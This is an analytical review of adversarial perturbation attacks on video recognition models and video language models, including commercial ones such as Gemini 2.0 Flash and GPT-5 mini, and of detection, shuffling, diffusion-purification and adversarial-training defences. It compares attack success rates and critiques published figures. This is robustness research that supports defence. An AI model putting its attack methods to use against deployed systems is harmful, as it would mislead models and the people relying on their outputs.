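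TAdaFormer, which adapts its temporal processing to each video, does stand out for its robustness. The attacks also changed its videos more than any other model's, as measured by mean squared error, which Plinskiy and colleagues take as a sign that fooling it requires a more visible perturbation. But the attacks on TAdaFormer ran for an average of 18.9 iterations, close to the limit of 20 for white-box attacks, so some of its robustness could disappear with a longer search.

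These averages also combine attacks of very different strength. Without a defence, five of the seven attacks listed succeeded in 88 to 93 per cent of cases across all models, and the other two in only 10 and 13 per cent. A model could therefore score well by resisting the two weak attacks while having almost no resistance to the other five.

A model with a low attack success rate in VCR-Bench may still be vulnerable to perturbations made on image surrogates. TPN is among the least vulnerable models in VCR-Bench, yet I2V with ResNet-101 fooled the two TPN models more often than any other target on Kinetics-400. TimeSformer is slightly easier to fool than TPN in VCR-Bench but was much harder to fool with image surrogates. These comparisons are imperfect because the TPN networks differ, and targeted and untargeted attacks may rank models differently. Still, white-box attacks test whether a harmful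 perturbation exists, while a transfer attack must also find it using the surrogate.

### Limits on comparing the figures

Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested one video per class, so their results rest on 101 videos from UCF-101 and 400 from Kinetics-400. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ videos, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for a success rate of 60 per cent on 101 videos, and about 4 for a rate of 75 per cent on 400 videos. The 34-point difference between NL-101 and TPN-50 on Kinetics-400 is far outside this range, but many of the differences on UCF-101 are not.

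When two targets receive the same videos, the comparison depends on the videos that fool one target but not the other. If $b$ videos fool only target A and $c$ fool only target B, the difference is $b-c$ videos, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$ if the targets are equally vulnerable. On UCF-101, I2V with ResNet-101 fooled NL-101 on 72 videos and NL-50 on 61, a difference of 11. If the targets differed on only 11 videos, all in the same direction, the difference would be more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If they differed on 51, split 31 to 20, it would be only about one and a half standard errors. Wei and colleagues do not report how many videos fooled both targets.

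The margin of error also leaves out variation between training runs. Training SlowFast-101 again from another random start would give a somewhat different target, and none of these comparisons repeats the training. The videos are also not typical, because every target has to classify them correctly when clean. They are probably easier than average, with wider classification margins, so attack success rates on them may be lower than on all the videos that a given target gets right. Adding a weak model to the comparison removes more of the difficult videos, which changes the test for all the other models.

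Naseer and colleagues used about 1,500 videos per dataset, which reduces the margin of error. However, only about 400 of their Something-Something v2 videos count towards the 3D ResNet's success rate, because it misclassified the rest before the attack. The margin for that rate is again about five points, so the small difference between the losses of TimeSformer and the 3D ResNet with DINO could easily be due to chance.

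Frame counts also differ. Wei and colleagues gave their targets 32 frames, Naseer and colleagues gave theirs eight, and the test on four video transformers used 16. A network that takes only eight frames has fewer to average over and probably less information about motion. Clean accuracy differs even between related networks. Naseer and colleagues' 3D ResNet classified 60.5 per cent of clean Kinetics-400 videos correctly, while Wei and colleagues' six targets, which also use 3D ResNets, all exceeded 75 per cent.

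Two groups ran nominally the same attack on the same four transformer designs and got very different success rates, which shows how much such details can matter. The attack averages gradients over time-shifted clips and uses a video surrogate. Gao and colleagues, using a 50-layer Slow network as the surrogate, report success rates of 4 to 11 per cent on VTN, TimeSformer, Motionformer and Video Swin. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* reports 32 to 51 per cent, with three other convolutional video networks as surrogates. The choice of surrogate could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the Slow network's perturbations fooled TPN-50 on 96.5 per cent of videos. The image ensembles' rates on transformers come from the paper with the higher figures, so another group might measure much lower ones.

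That paper's I2V results for UCF-101 also contain a copying error. The rate under NL-101 is the average that Wei and colleagues report for NL-50, and the figures after it are also one column too far left. The last column repeats Kinetics-400 figures from another table. Ranking the targets by this table gives the wrong order. The paper's I2V figures for Kinetics-400 do match Wei and colleagues' figures.

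None of these studies appears to report how random noise with a budget of 16 affects the same targets. Naseer and colleagues' FGSM results are a partial substitute, because FGSM perturbations are all almost the same size and differ mainly in their pattern. On UCF-101, one FGSM step reduced the 3D ResNet's accuracy to about 25 per cent with any of the three DeiT models as the surrogate, 32 per cent with DINO and 38.5 per cent with CLIP. The pattern therefore changes accuracy by at least 13 points, but even CLIP's removed more than half of the 3D ResNet's correct answers. Randomly adding or subtracting 16 at every pixel value might do much of the same damage, and might do less to TimeSformer. Testing this noise on both targets would require no surrogate and would show how much of the apparent difference in transfer is only a difference in tolerance to noise.

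## Image surrogates compared with video surrogates

Trained action recognition models are available online, so an attacker can use one as the surrogate instead of an image classifier. Against 3D-convolutional targets, however, simple attacks made on video models transfer less well than I2V perturbations made on a single image classifier. This is surprising because a video model's gradients depend on how the frames relate to each other, and the model may have the same list of actions as the target and may even have been trained on the same videos.

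### Why iterative attacks on video models transfer badly

Wei and colleagues ran standard attacks on three video models and tested the adversarial videos from each model on the targets with the other two architectures. The table gives average success rates on Kinetics-400. For comparison, the last column gives the average of their I2V results with ResNet-101 over the same four targets.

| Video surrogate | Targets | BIM (%) | FGSM (%) | Temporal Translation (%) | TAP (%) | I2V on ResNet-101 (%) |
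|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-101 | SlowFast, TPN | 10.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 82.3 |
| SlowFast-101 | NL, TPN | 11.6 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 50.9 | 74.6 |
| TPN-101 | NL, SlowFast | 18.4 | 58.9 | 20.3 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

I2V had the highest rate in every row. It also had the highest rate on UCF-101, where it led TAP (Transferable Adversarial Perturbations) from TPN-101 by only two points.

BIM hardly transfers, while a single FGSM step transfers far better. Wei and colleagues conclude only that attacks designed for images do not suit video. The most likely reason is that BIM overfits to the surrogate, as iterative attacks often do. Results for PGD in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* support this explanation. On Kinetics-400, PGD fooled the three 101-layer surrogates on 91 to 95 per cent of videos, but it fooled the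 50-layer versions of the same networks on only 14 per cent (NL), 36 per cent (SlowFast) and 34 per cent (TPN).

FGSM's larger changes probably matter too. An attack that takes ten steps of 1.6 moves a pixel value by the full 16 only if all ten steps go the same way. A value that moves up seven times and down three times ends at 6.4. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its success rates to between 33 and 52 per cent, which fits either explanation, because momentum reduces overfitting and also keeps pixel values moving in one direction. To separate the two, one could enlarge every change in a finished BIM perturbation to 16, keeping its sign. If the perturbation then transferred as well as FGSM's, size would be the main cause.

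### Averaging over shifts in time

Temporal Translation, which Wei, Chen and colleagues introduced, tries to keep the perturbation from fitting one model's temporal pattern. At each step it shifts the clip in time by several different amounts, computes a gradient for each shifted clip, moves the gradients back to the frames they belong to, and averages them. With $h$ for the video surrogate, $T_s$ for a shift by $s$ frames and $S$ for the set of shifts, the attack in its simplest form increases

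$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} J\big(h(T_s(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

If the surrogate relies mostly on every fourth frame, much as Hwang and colleagues found for I3D, the other frames in an unshifted clip get their gradients from parts of the network that hardly affect the decision. With shifts of zero to three frames, every frame is in a sensitive position at one of the shifts. The perturbation should then depend less on which frames the surrogate relies on.

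Published results disagree on how well Temporal Translation works. Wei and colleagues found that, with TPN-101 as the surrogate, it did only two points better than BIM. The background-mixup paper reports much higher success rates for the same method and groups of targets, averaging 68 per cent from NL-101, 59 from SlowFast-101 and 61 from TPN-101. The two groups probably ran Temporal Translation with different settings. Easier videos or weaker targets do not explain the gap, at least for NL-101, where the paper's PGD average of 14 per cent is close to the 11 per cent that Wei and colleagues report for BIM. Even the higher figures are below those for I2V on ResNet-101. The averaging also takes about 17 times as much computation as PGD.

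### Attacking features and refining the result

The strongest of the older attacks on video models work on features, as I2V does. TAP pushes the clean and perturbed features apart in the surrogate's intermediate layers, in addition to raising the classification loss, and it favours smooth perturbations. A second method, ILAF (a flexible version of the intermediate-level attack), starts from a finished perturbation and refines it. Researchers call this fine-tuning, although it changes the perturbation and leaves the model's weights alone. If the first perturbation shifts the features of a chosen layer by $\Delta_0$, ILAF looks for a perturbation with a shift $\Delta$ that maximises

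$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|\Delta_0\|}+\frac{\Delta\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}.$$

The first term makes the shift longer, the second keeps it pointing the same way, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The idea is that the first attack has already found a harmful direction, and a larger shift in the middle of the network is more likely to carry over to another network.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on TPN-101, using Kinetics-400. Refinement raised the average success rate of TAP from 67.8 to 82.6 per cent and that of an iterative attack with momentum from 52.5 to 81.1 per cent, so TAP lost most of its initial advantage. I2V on the image model DenseNet-121 reached 81.7 per cent, and Wang and colleagues' own attack, which links the frames, reached 84.0 per cent. They conclude that an attacker loses nothing by using image models, which take fewer resources to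 train.

However, these averages cover different sets of targets. Wang and colleagues leave out targets with the surrogate's own architecture, so the TPN-101 averages exclude both TPN models. DenseNet-121 resembles none of the targets, so by the same rule its average includes all six. The TPN models were the easiest for I2V to fool when ResNet-101 was the surrogate. Wang and colleagues don't report results by target for DenseNet-121, but they do for other image surrogates, which allows a fairer comparison.

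| Surrogate | Attack | NL and SlowFast only (%) | All six targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPN-101 | TAP | 67.8 | – |
| TPN-101 | TAP, refined | 82.6 | – |
| ResNet-101 | I2V | 68.6 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Linked frames | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Four image models | I2V | 74.1 | 78.8 |
| Four image models | Linked frames | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | Linked frames | – | 84.0 |

Leaving out the TPN targets lowers the linked attack's average by about six points with ResNet-101 and three with the four image models. A similar drop would put the average with DenseNet-121 at 78 to 81 per cent, and it cannot be below 76 because the rates on the two TPN models cannot exceed 100. On the same targets, the refined attack on TPN-101 probably leads by a few points.

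That lead depends on the choice of video model. Wei and colleagues also refined attacks made on NL-101 and SlowFast-101, and their ensemble of image models did better than either. On UCF-101, the ensemble did better than the refined attacks made on all three video models. Wang and colleagues refined only the perturbations made on a video model, but ILAF needs only a starting perturbation and a layer of features, so an attacker could apply it to I2V as well.

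### Mixing in another scene

Background Mixup-induced Temporal Consistency (BMTC) is a more recent attack that uses video surrogates. It exploits the link between actions and places. Surfers are usually at sea, so a faint trace of the sea in a video of something else may push a network towards "surfing".

The attacker takes one video from each action class and removes the people and the objects involved in the action, leaving only the backgrounds. The attacker then trains the surrogate further to recognise these backgrounds as well as actions. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a background to mix into each frame. Its reward is higher when the mixed video misleads the surrogate, when it misleads several other models, and when neighbouring frames get similar backgrounds.

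The mixed frame is 80 per cent original and 20 per cent background. Mixing alone could change a pixel value by up to 51, so the attack limits the change to 16. Mixing already reaches this limit wherever the background differs from the original by 80 levels or more. Ten steps of PGD then alter the frame to push the surrogate's prediction towards the action in the video the background came from. An additional loss encourages similar gradients in neighbouring frames.

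In tests on UCF-101, PGD succeeded 9 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the target. Mixing in backgrounds raised that to between 35 and 60 per cent, and the complete attack reached 53 to 77 per cent. Removing the loss on neighbouring gradients lowered the rates by 8 to 12 points, so consistency over time helps this attack. But much of the gain comes from the backgrounds, which an image model can also recognise.

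The paper reports that BMTC succeeds more often than attacks with image surrogates on all six convolutional targets. But its figures for the image attacks are averages over AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16. Three of these are weak surrogates, and an attacker would use the best one. The next table compares BMTC with the linked attack of Wang and colleagues on ResNet-101 alone, averaged over the same targets.

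| Video surrogate for BMTC | Kinetics-400, BMTC (%) | Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 (%) | UCF-101, BMTC (%) | UCF-101, ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-101 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 62.1 | 68.3 |
| SlowFast-101 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| TPN-101 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

ResNet-101 matches or beats the video surrogates in five of the six comparisons. The two groups may have used different videos and separately trained targets, so the smaller gaps mean little, but BMTC no longer has a clear advantage over image surrogates.

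The advantage is real against video transformers. The table gives the range of results across the three video surrogates and, for each target, the better result from the two image ensembles in the extended version of I2V.

| Target | Temporal Translation (%) | Image ensemble (%) | BMTC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTN | 46.8–51.3 | 54.0 | 67.3–72.5 |
| TimeSformer | 37.8–45.5 | 43.8 | 61.3–66.5 |
| Motionformer | 36.3–44.0 | 39.5 | 57.8–60.0 |
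| Video Swin | 32.3–41.5 | 56.3 | 66.5–69.8 |

BMTC beats the image ensemble by at least ten points on every target, whichever video surrogate it uses. Temporal Translation, which also uses video surrogates, does about as well as the image ensemble on TimeSformer and Motionformer and worse on the other two targets. Using a video surrogate therefore doesn't by itself explain BMTC's lead. The image ensemble is also a weaker baseline than it could be, since it perturbs each frame separately and apparently contains only convolutional models.

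BMTC has two other advantages. First, it rewards backgrounds that mislead three further models, which the paper calls black-box target models. If these include the models it later attacks, BMTC learns from their outputs and is no longer a pure transfer attack. Second, the video surrogates and the targets were both trained on Kinetics-400. In experiments by Naseer and colleagues, temporal prompts lost almost all of their benefit when they came from a different dataset. A video surrogate trained on other videos might likewise lose much of its advantage, but the comparison does not include one.

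### Video foundation models as surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data can instead use the large pretrained model that the target was probably built on. *From Pretrain to Pain* does this with an attack called TVA (Transferable Video Attack). It needs no labels and maximises the sum of three losses computed on the pretrained model's features for each frame.

The first is the total absolute difference between clean and perturbed features. The second is a contrastive loss. Writing $z_i$ for the clean features of frame $i$ and $z'_i$ for the perturbed ones, one half of it is the average over $i$ of

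$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar frames count. The other half swaps the roles of clean and perturbed features. The paper describes this loss as aligning the two, but maximising it does the reverse, making a perturbed frame less similar to its own clean version than other frames are.

The third loss compares neighbouring perturbed frames:

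$$L_{\text{TC}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z'_t,\,z'_{t+1})\big).$$

Despite its name, the paper's temporal consistency loss, $L_{\text{TC}}$, pushes neighbouring frames apart. The attack has to maximise the first loss to do any harm, and it adds all three losses with the same sign, so it also maximises $L_{\text{TC}}$. Wang and colleagues' adjacency loss has the same aim. BMTC's consistency loss works in the opposite direction, but on gradients rather than features.

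The temporal loss, which pushes frames apart, contributed little to this attack. The main test was temporal action detection, the task of finding when each action in a long video starts and ends. Four detectors scored about 50 out of 100 on clean videos from the THUMOS14 dataset. The attack lowered their average to 9.9 with momentum and only the first loss. Adding the temporal loss lowered it to 9.1, while adding the contrastive loss instead lowered it to 1.4. Using all three losses lowered it to 1.2.

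The scores are so low, even at half the usual budget, largely because the surrogate, VideoMAE, is also part of the target. Three of the detectors use it as a frozen backbone, and the fourth, AdaTAD, uses a version that its developers trained further. A plain iterative attack on the original VideoMAE lowered the scores of the first three to between 7 and 8 but AdaTAD's only to 21, so further training protects the target to some extent. These results do not show how well VideoMAE would work as a surrogate against an unrelated video network, and the paper does not compare TVA with I2V or any other attack made on an image classifier.

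One of TVA's surrogates is nonetheless an image model, SigLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. TVA used it to attack LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts videos, and overturned 76 per cent of the correct answers to questions about actions. An ordinary iterative attack with momentum on SigLIP overturned 68 per cent. Averaged over a wider set of tasks in the benchmark MVBench, the two attacks were almost equal, at 52.8 and 51.5 per cent. With the budget raised to 16, perturbations made on SigLIP also overturned 49 per cent of correct answers about actions from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33 per cent from GPT-5 mini, two commercial models whose weights the attacker did not have.

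### Image surrogates against video language models

Huang and colleagues compare image and video surrogates more directly, on models that answer free-text questions about videos. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, uses BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a language model. A module called the Q-Former translates the encoder's visual features into a form the language model can use.

The attack divides the video into short segments and computes a perturbation only for the first frame of each. These key frames make up 30 per cent of all frames. The image encoder produces one feature vector for each patch of a key frame. The attack averages these vectors separately over time and over the patches in each frame, and makes both sets of averages less similar to their clean versions. Averaging over time should favour changes that the key frames share, as frame blending does. Two further losses make the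 Q-Former's output less similar to its clean version and to a written description of the video.

GPT-4o-mini writes that description from the question and its correct answer. Using the question alone, which doesn't require the attacker to know the answer, lowered the average success rate by only one point.

The attack copies each key frame's perturbation to the other frames in its segment. The average success rate over four target models was 58.0 per cent with copying and 32.7 per cent without it. Interpolating between key frames gave 52.6 per cent, and using estimated motion to move the perturbation with the objects in the picture gave 42.7 per cent. A perturbation evidently does not have to follow the scene over a few frames, and warping it may spoil the pattern.

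Success rates can overstate an attack's effect because they count only correct answers that become wrong, and some answers change under almost any disturbance. One weak attack made on Chat-UniVi had a success rate of 21.5 per cent against Video-LLaMA, but Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy fell only from 53.8 to 53.3 per cent because nearly as many wrong answers became right. Accuracy is therefore the better guide here, and the table gives it for the question set MSVD-QA. The third column shows the strongest result with any of the other three video language models as the surrogate, using an attack that perturbs only the frames the surrogate samples.

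| Target | Clean (%) | Another video language model (%) | I2V on CLIP (%) | I2V-MLLM on BLIP-2 (%) | Target's own weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9 | 58.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| VideoChat | 60.2 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 26.1 | 23.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8 | 50.8 | 46.5 | 17.1 | 23.9 |

Frame-wise I2V on CLIP was more effective than attacks on any video surrogate against three of the four targets, and I2V-MLLM was more effective against all four. Uncovered frames explain only part of this difference. Even when the perturbations made on Video-LLaMA were copied to those frames, they averaged 22 per cent against the other three models, compared with 36 per cent for I2V on CLIP. The attacks on video models also use a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrogate.

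I2V-MLLM does nearly as well as the attack that knows the target's weights, with success rates of 46 to 75 per cent compared with 52 to 69. On a second question set, MSRVTT-QA, its four rates average 60.8 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 58.3). On Video-LLaMA it beats the attack with full access. An attacker who has the weights can run any attack that an outsider can, so this result mainly shows that the full-access attack was not strong.

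Some of the success may come from image encoders inside the targets. Video-LLaMA and VideoChat, the two models that I2V-MLLM fooled most often, use the same kind of image encoder and Q-Former as BLIP-2. But these two models may simply be easier to fool, since perturbations made on LLaVA, an image-and-text model without a Q-Former, also worked best against them, with success rates of 57 and 50 per cent compared with 43 and 41 per cent for the others.

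## Defences and the visibility of the perturbation

The targets discussed so far classified the attacked frames as they received them. A defender can instead look for signs of an attack, alter the video before classifying it, or train the model on attacked videos. Comparing frames over time helps with the first two, because a real scene usually changes gradually, while a perturbation can change abruptly. AdvIT, temporal shuffling and VideoPure are defences that use time, but they were tested only on perturbations made on the target itself or on another video model. How well they would stop perturbations made on image classifiers can only be inferred.

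### Checking whether frames agree

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, predict each frame from an earlier one and check whether the model treats the two alike. The detector works in four steps:

1. It estimates the optical flow between the two frames, that is, how far each pixel has moved.
2. It adds a little random noise to the flow and moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, which gives a "pseudo frame".
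3. It runs the model on the real frame and on the pseudo frame.
4. It raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

For action recognition, the detector replaces the whole clip with pseudo frames. The target was an image network followed by an LSTM, which scores every action at every frame. If $P$ is the probability distribution over all these scores for the real clip and $\hat P$ the one for the pseudo clip, the measure of disagreement is

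$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the distributions are equal.

Xiao and colleagues report detecting more than 95 per cent of adversarial frames across four tasks, in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Their action recognition test used the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and colleagues, computed with the target model's weights. Xiao and colleagues varied the perturbation budget only on other tasks. For object detection, they report the AUC, which is the chance that a random attacked frame looks more suspicious than a random clean one. When they compared each frame with one earlier frame, the AUC was 98.3 per cent at a budget of 2 and 88.3 per cent at 16. With five earlier frames, the AUC at 16 was 97.9 per cent.

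AdvIT does not alter the video, so its drawback is false alarms rather than lost accuracy. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which a thousand are attacked, and AdvIT wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag about 50,000 clean videos and at most 1,000 attacked ones.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to fool the model on both the real frame and the pseudo frames, averaging over 30 samples of the flow noise. The detection rate hardly changed. In their formula, however, the attacker alters only the current frame and so affects the pseudo frame only through the estimated motion. An attacker who perturbs the whole video also controls the earlier frames.

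Judging by its mechanism, the detector would probably miss some perturbations made on image classifiers. If a scene is still and every frame carries the same perturbation, the pseudo frame would be almost identical to the real one, perturbation included, so the model would give both the same wrong answer. Perturbations that change from frame to frame should be easier to catch. The attack of Kim and colleagues, for example, makes neighbouring frames unusually dissimilar, which a defender could look for with an ordinary image classifier.

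Comparing only the final labels might still miss the attack. A clip of pseudo frames is roughly the original clip delayed by one frame, and the perturbation of Kim and colleagues works about equally well from any starting point, so both clips could get the same wrong label. The defender would need to compare per-frame outputs or features, which not every video network provides.

I2V lies between these cases because it gives similar frames similar perturbations, but motion may make it detectable. When Huang and colleagues moved perturbations along with the objects in a video, their attack succeeded less often than when they copied the perturbations without moving them. AdvIT also moves the perturbation with the objects when it builds a pseudo frame, so the pseudo frame may fool the model less than the real frame does, and AdvIT would flag the difference.

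*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) detects attacked frames by comparing adjacent frames, then tries to repair them. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that part of this repair rebuilds frames from clean neighbours and that the method was evaluated only on black-box attacks. I2V perturbs every frame, so it leaves no clean neighbours to rebuild from. *PAT* (2021) trains its detector on artificial noise, so it needs no examples of real attacks. It takes about 0.01 seconds per video and reports good detection of both sparse and dense attacks on UCF-101 and Jester, a dataset of hand gestures.

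### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler defence in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. The defence rebuilds the clip in blocks of $h_2$ consecutive frames, each copied from a random starting frame at most $h_1$ frames from the block's position. It repeats this ten times and combines the model's predictions. For I3D, the best settings were $h_1=3$ and $h_2=4$.

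The tests used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four target models classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defence is 100 per cent. The attack was BIM with a budget of 4, a quarter of the usual limit in image-surrogate attacks. The last column shows results against an attacker who uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random shuffles.

| Target | Clean, shuffled (%) | BIM, no defence (%) | BIM, shuffled (%) | EOT, shuffled (%) |
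|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7 | 0.3 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 2.3 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 8.3 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 1.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

The attacker who knew about the shuffling and used EOT did worse on all four targets than the one who didn't know and used BIM. The EOT attack was evidently poor, and the result cannot reflect the strength of the defence, since the informed attacker could also have run BIM.

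Later tests confirm this. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked NL and SlowFast models defended by shuffling, again with a budget of 4. Ordinary PGD left accuracy at 74 to 86 per cent, but a better EOT attack reduced it to 3 to 6 per cent. Temporal Translation reduced it to 4 to 13 per cent without using any knowledge of the defence, presumably because it already averages over shifted clips. In the VCR-Bench tests of Plinskiy and colleagues, with a budget of 8, shuffling raised average accuracy under BIM only from 5.2 to 5.3 per cent.

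Shuffling stops ordinary BIM because a perturbation made on a video model depends on its position in the clip. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues took single frames from attacked videos and repeated each one throughout a clip. I3D recognised 61 per cent of these clips, and 69 per cent of clips made the same way from clean frames. The perturbation on a frame therefore had little effect when repeated in every position, although it had helped to fool the model in its original one.

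I2V perturbations don't depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling an attacked video gives exactly the video that I2V would have made from the shuffled original. Shuffling can help as a defence only if I2V is worse at fooling models on shuffled videos than on normal ones, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Frame-wise perturbations from image classifiers will probably survive shuffling, although nobody seems to have tested this.

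Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *FeatureFool*. They extract one pattern from a 3D-convolutional network and add it to every frame. The pattern fooled C3D and I3D on 70 to 74 per cent of videos before frame shuffling and 62 to 66 per cent after it. The pattern comes from a video network but, like I2V's perturbations, does not depend on a frame's place in the clip.

Shuffling might work better against the universal perturbation of Kim and colleagues if differences between neighbouring frames help the attack succeed. But with $h_2=4$, shuffling leaves three of every four transitions between frames unchanged.

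### Purification with a diffusion model

VideoPure tries to remove the perturbation itself. It relies on ModelScope, a diffusion model for video, and proceeds as follows:

1. It encodes the video in the compressed form that ModelScope works on.
2. It adds noise over six of the model's 50 steps. The noise is not random: at each step, the diffusion model predicts noise for the first frame, and VideoPure copies it to all the others.
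3. It removes the noise step by step. Each step yields an estimate of the clean video, which VideoPure pushes away from the input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
4. It decodes the seven estimates, classifies each one and takes a majority vote.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues used about 100 videos from each dataset, all of which the undefended models classify correctly. The table gives accuracy with VideoPure at a budget of 4. The last two attacks, BPDA and Diffattack, are adaptive. BPDA computes gradients as if the defence left the video unchanged, while Diffattack computes them through the diffusion steps.

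| Target | Dataset | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Temporal Translation (%) | PGD with BPDA (%) | PGD with Diffattack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | UCF-101 | 96 | 94.1 | 55.4 | 100 | 89.1 |
| SlowFast | UCF-101 | 98 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 63.4 |
| NL | Kinetics-400 | 91 | 90.0 | 61.0 | 98.0 | 81.0 |
| SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | 93 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 71.0 |

Again, the attack was often weaker when the attacker knew the defence. Against NL on UCF-101, PGD with BPDA left accuracy higher than on clean videos. The same happened at a budget of 16, where ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 73.3 per cent and the adaptive version left it at 100. VideoPure is designed to make its gradients hard to follow, so these figures mainly show that the attacker's search failed. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the lowest figure in each row is a better guide to robustness than the average.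 By that standard, VideoPure keeps 55 to 66 per cent accuracy, compared with the averages of 79 to 86 per cent over six attacks that Jiang, Chen and colleagues report.

The transfer test is the closest to the attacks this report covers, because it used a budget of 16 and gave the attacker no access to the target model or the defence. It used Temporal Translation with momentum to make perturbations on NL to attack SlowFast, and on SlowFast to attack NL.

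| Defence | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
| Shuffling | 33.3 |
| JPEG compression | 34.5 |
| DiffPure | 48.7 |
| VideoPure | 50.8 |

DiffPure is an earlier purification method for images, run here with the same video diffusion model. It takes 37.8 seconds per video, while VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds on the same graphics card. Purification works on some videos, but about half still fool the target model. Shuffling the frames makes almost no difference, which suggests that perturbations that transfer between video models already depend little on exact frame order. Jiang, Chen and colleagues cite I2V but do not test an image surrogate.

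VideoPure may be particularly weak against temporally consistent perturbations. Without the noise copying in step 2 and the later steps, the diffusion model restores much of the perturbation along with the video, and accuracy under PGD is only 36.6 per cent. Copying the first frame's noise raises accuracy to 94.1 per cent, because the noise no longer fits the other frames exactly and fine detail is lost. But if the scene is nearly still and every frame carries the same perturbation, the first frame's noise should fit the other frames well. The perturbation could then survive, though this is also an inference.

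Jiang, Chen and colleagues explain the weaker results against Temporal Translation differently, suggesting that the attack distorts the estimated motion. However, when they switched off both optimisation losses, which removes the need for a motion estimate, accuracy under that attack was nearly the same: 54.5 per cent, compared with 55.4 with the losses on.

### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the video. Each training step perturbs the current batch of videos with an attack, then updates the model's weights using the perturbed videos. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. This requires especially heavy computation for video because each clip contains many frames.

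Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, train with a single-step attack, which on its own can produce a model that resists little besides single-step attacks. They therefore separate coarse structure from fine detail in every frame and shift the detail in time by a few frames, which discourages the model from relying on it. An added loss trains the model to give the same prediction under weak and strong versions of this treatment. They report that training is nearly 490 per cent faster. They also report an average accuracy of 41.05 per cent under strong attacks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which is almost ten points above an earlier defence but means the models still fail on most attacked videos.

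Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, found on UCF-101 that adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget than the attacker's gave more robust models. They also found that the best step size for an attack grows in proportion to its budget, so an attack with a badly chosen step size can make a defence look stronger than it is.

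A model that resists every perturbation within a budget also resists those made on image classifiers within the same budget. Accuracy measured under attack doesn't guarantee this, because a test covers only the perturbations its attacks find. Defenders could also train on perturbations made on image classifiers. Running I2V on every training clip would take far more computation than PGD, but adding a universal perturbation takes almost none once it has been made. However, the model might learn to ignore only that pattern.

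### Compression, resizing and cameras

Most online videos are compressed and resized, so an attack that fails after these operations has little practical value. JPEG compression hardly affected the transfer attacks in the table above. In VCR-Bench, cropping and resizing raised accuracy under BIM from 5.2 to 9.2 per cent, and rotation raised it to 14.0 per cent. Plinskiy and colleagues use adaptive attacks where the defence allows it, so these simple operations might work better against an attacker who does not expect them. Their published results omit JPEG and VideoPure, although the benchmark includes both.

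A filter that takes the median of neighbouring frames slightly lowered accuracy under BIM, to 3.8 per cent. Such a filter can leave an alternating perturbation at full strength. For example, if a still pixel changes by +16, −16 and +16 in three successive frames, the median change is +16, so the filter only delays the perturbation by one frame. Averaging the same frames would cancel most of it.

Video codecs usually predict a frame from others and store only the difference. A constant perturbation therefore needs little extra data after it first appears, while one that changes at every frame needs new data each time. Strong video compression should remove more of the changing perturbation, but the JPEG results can't confirm this because JPEG compresses each frame separately.

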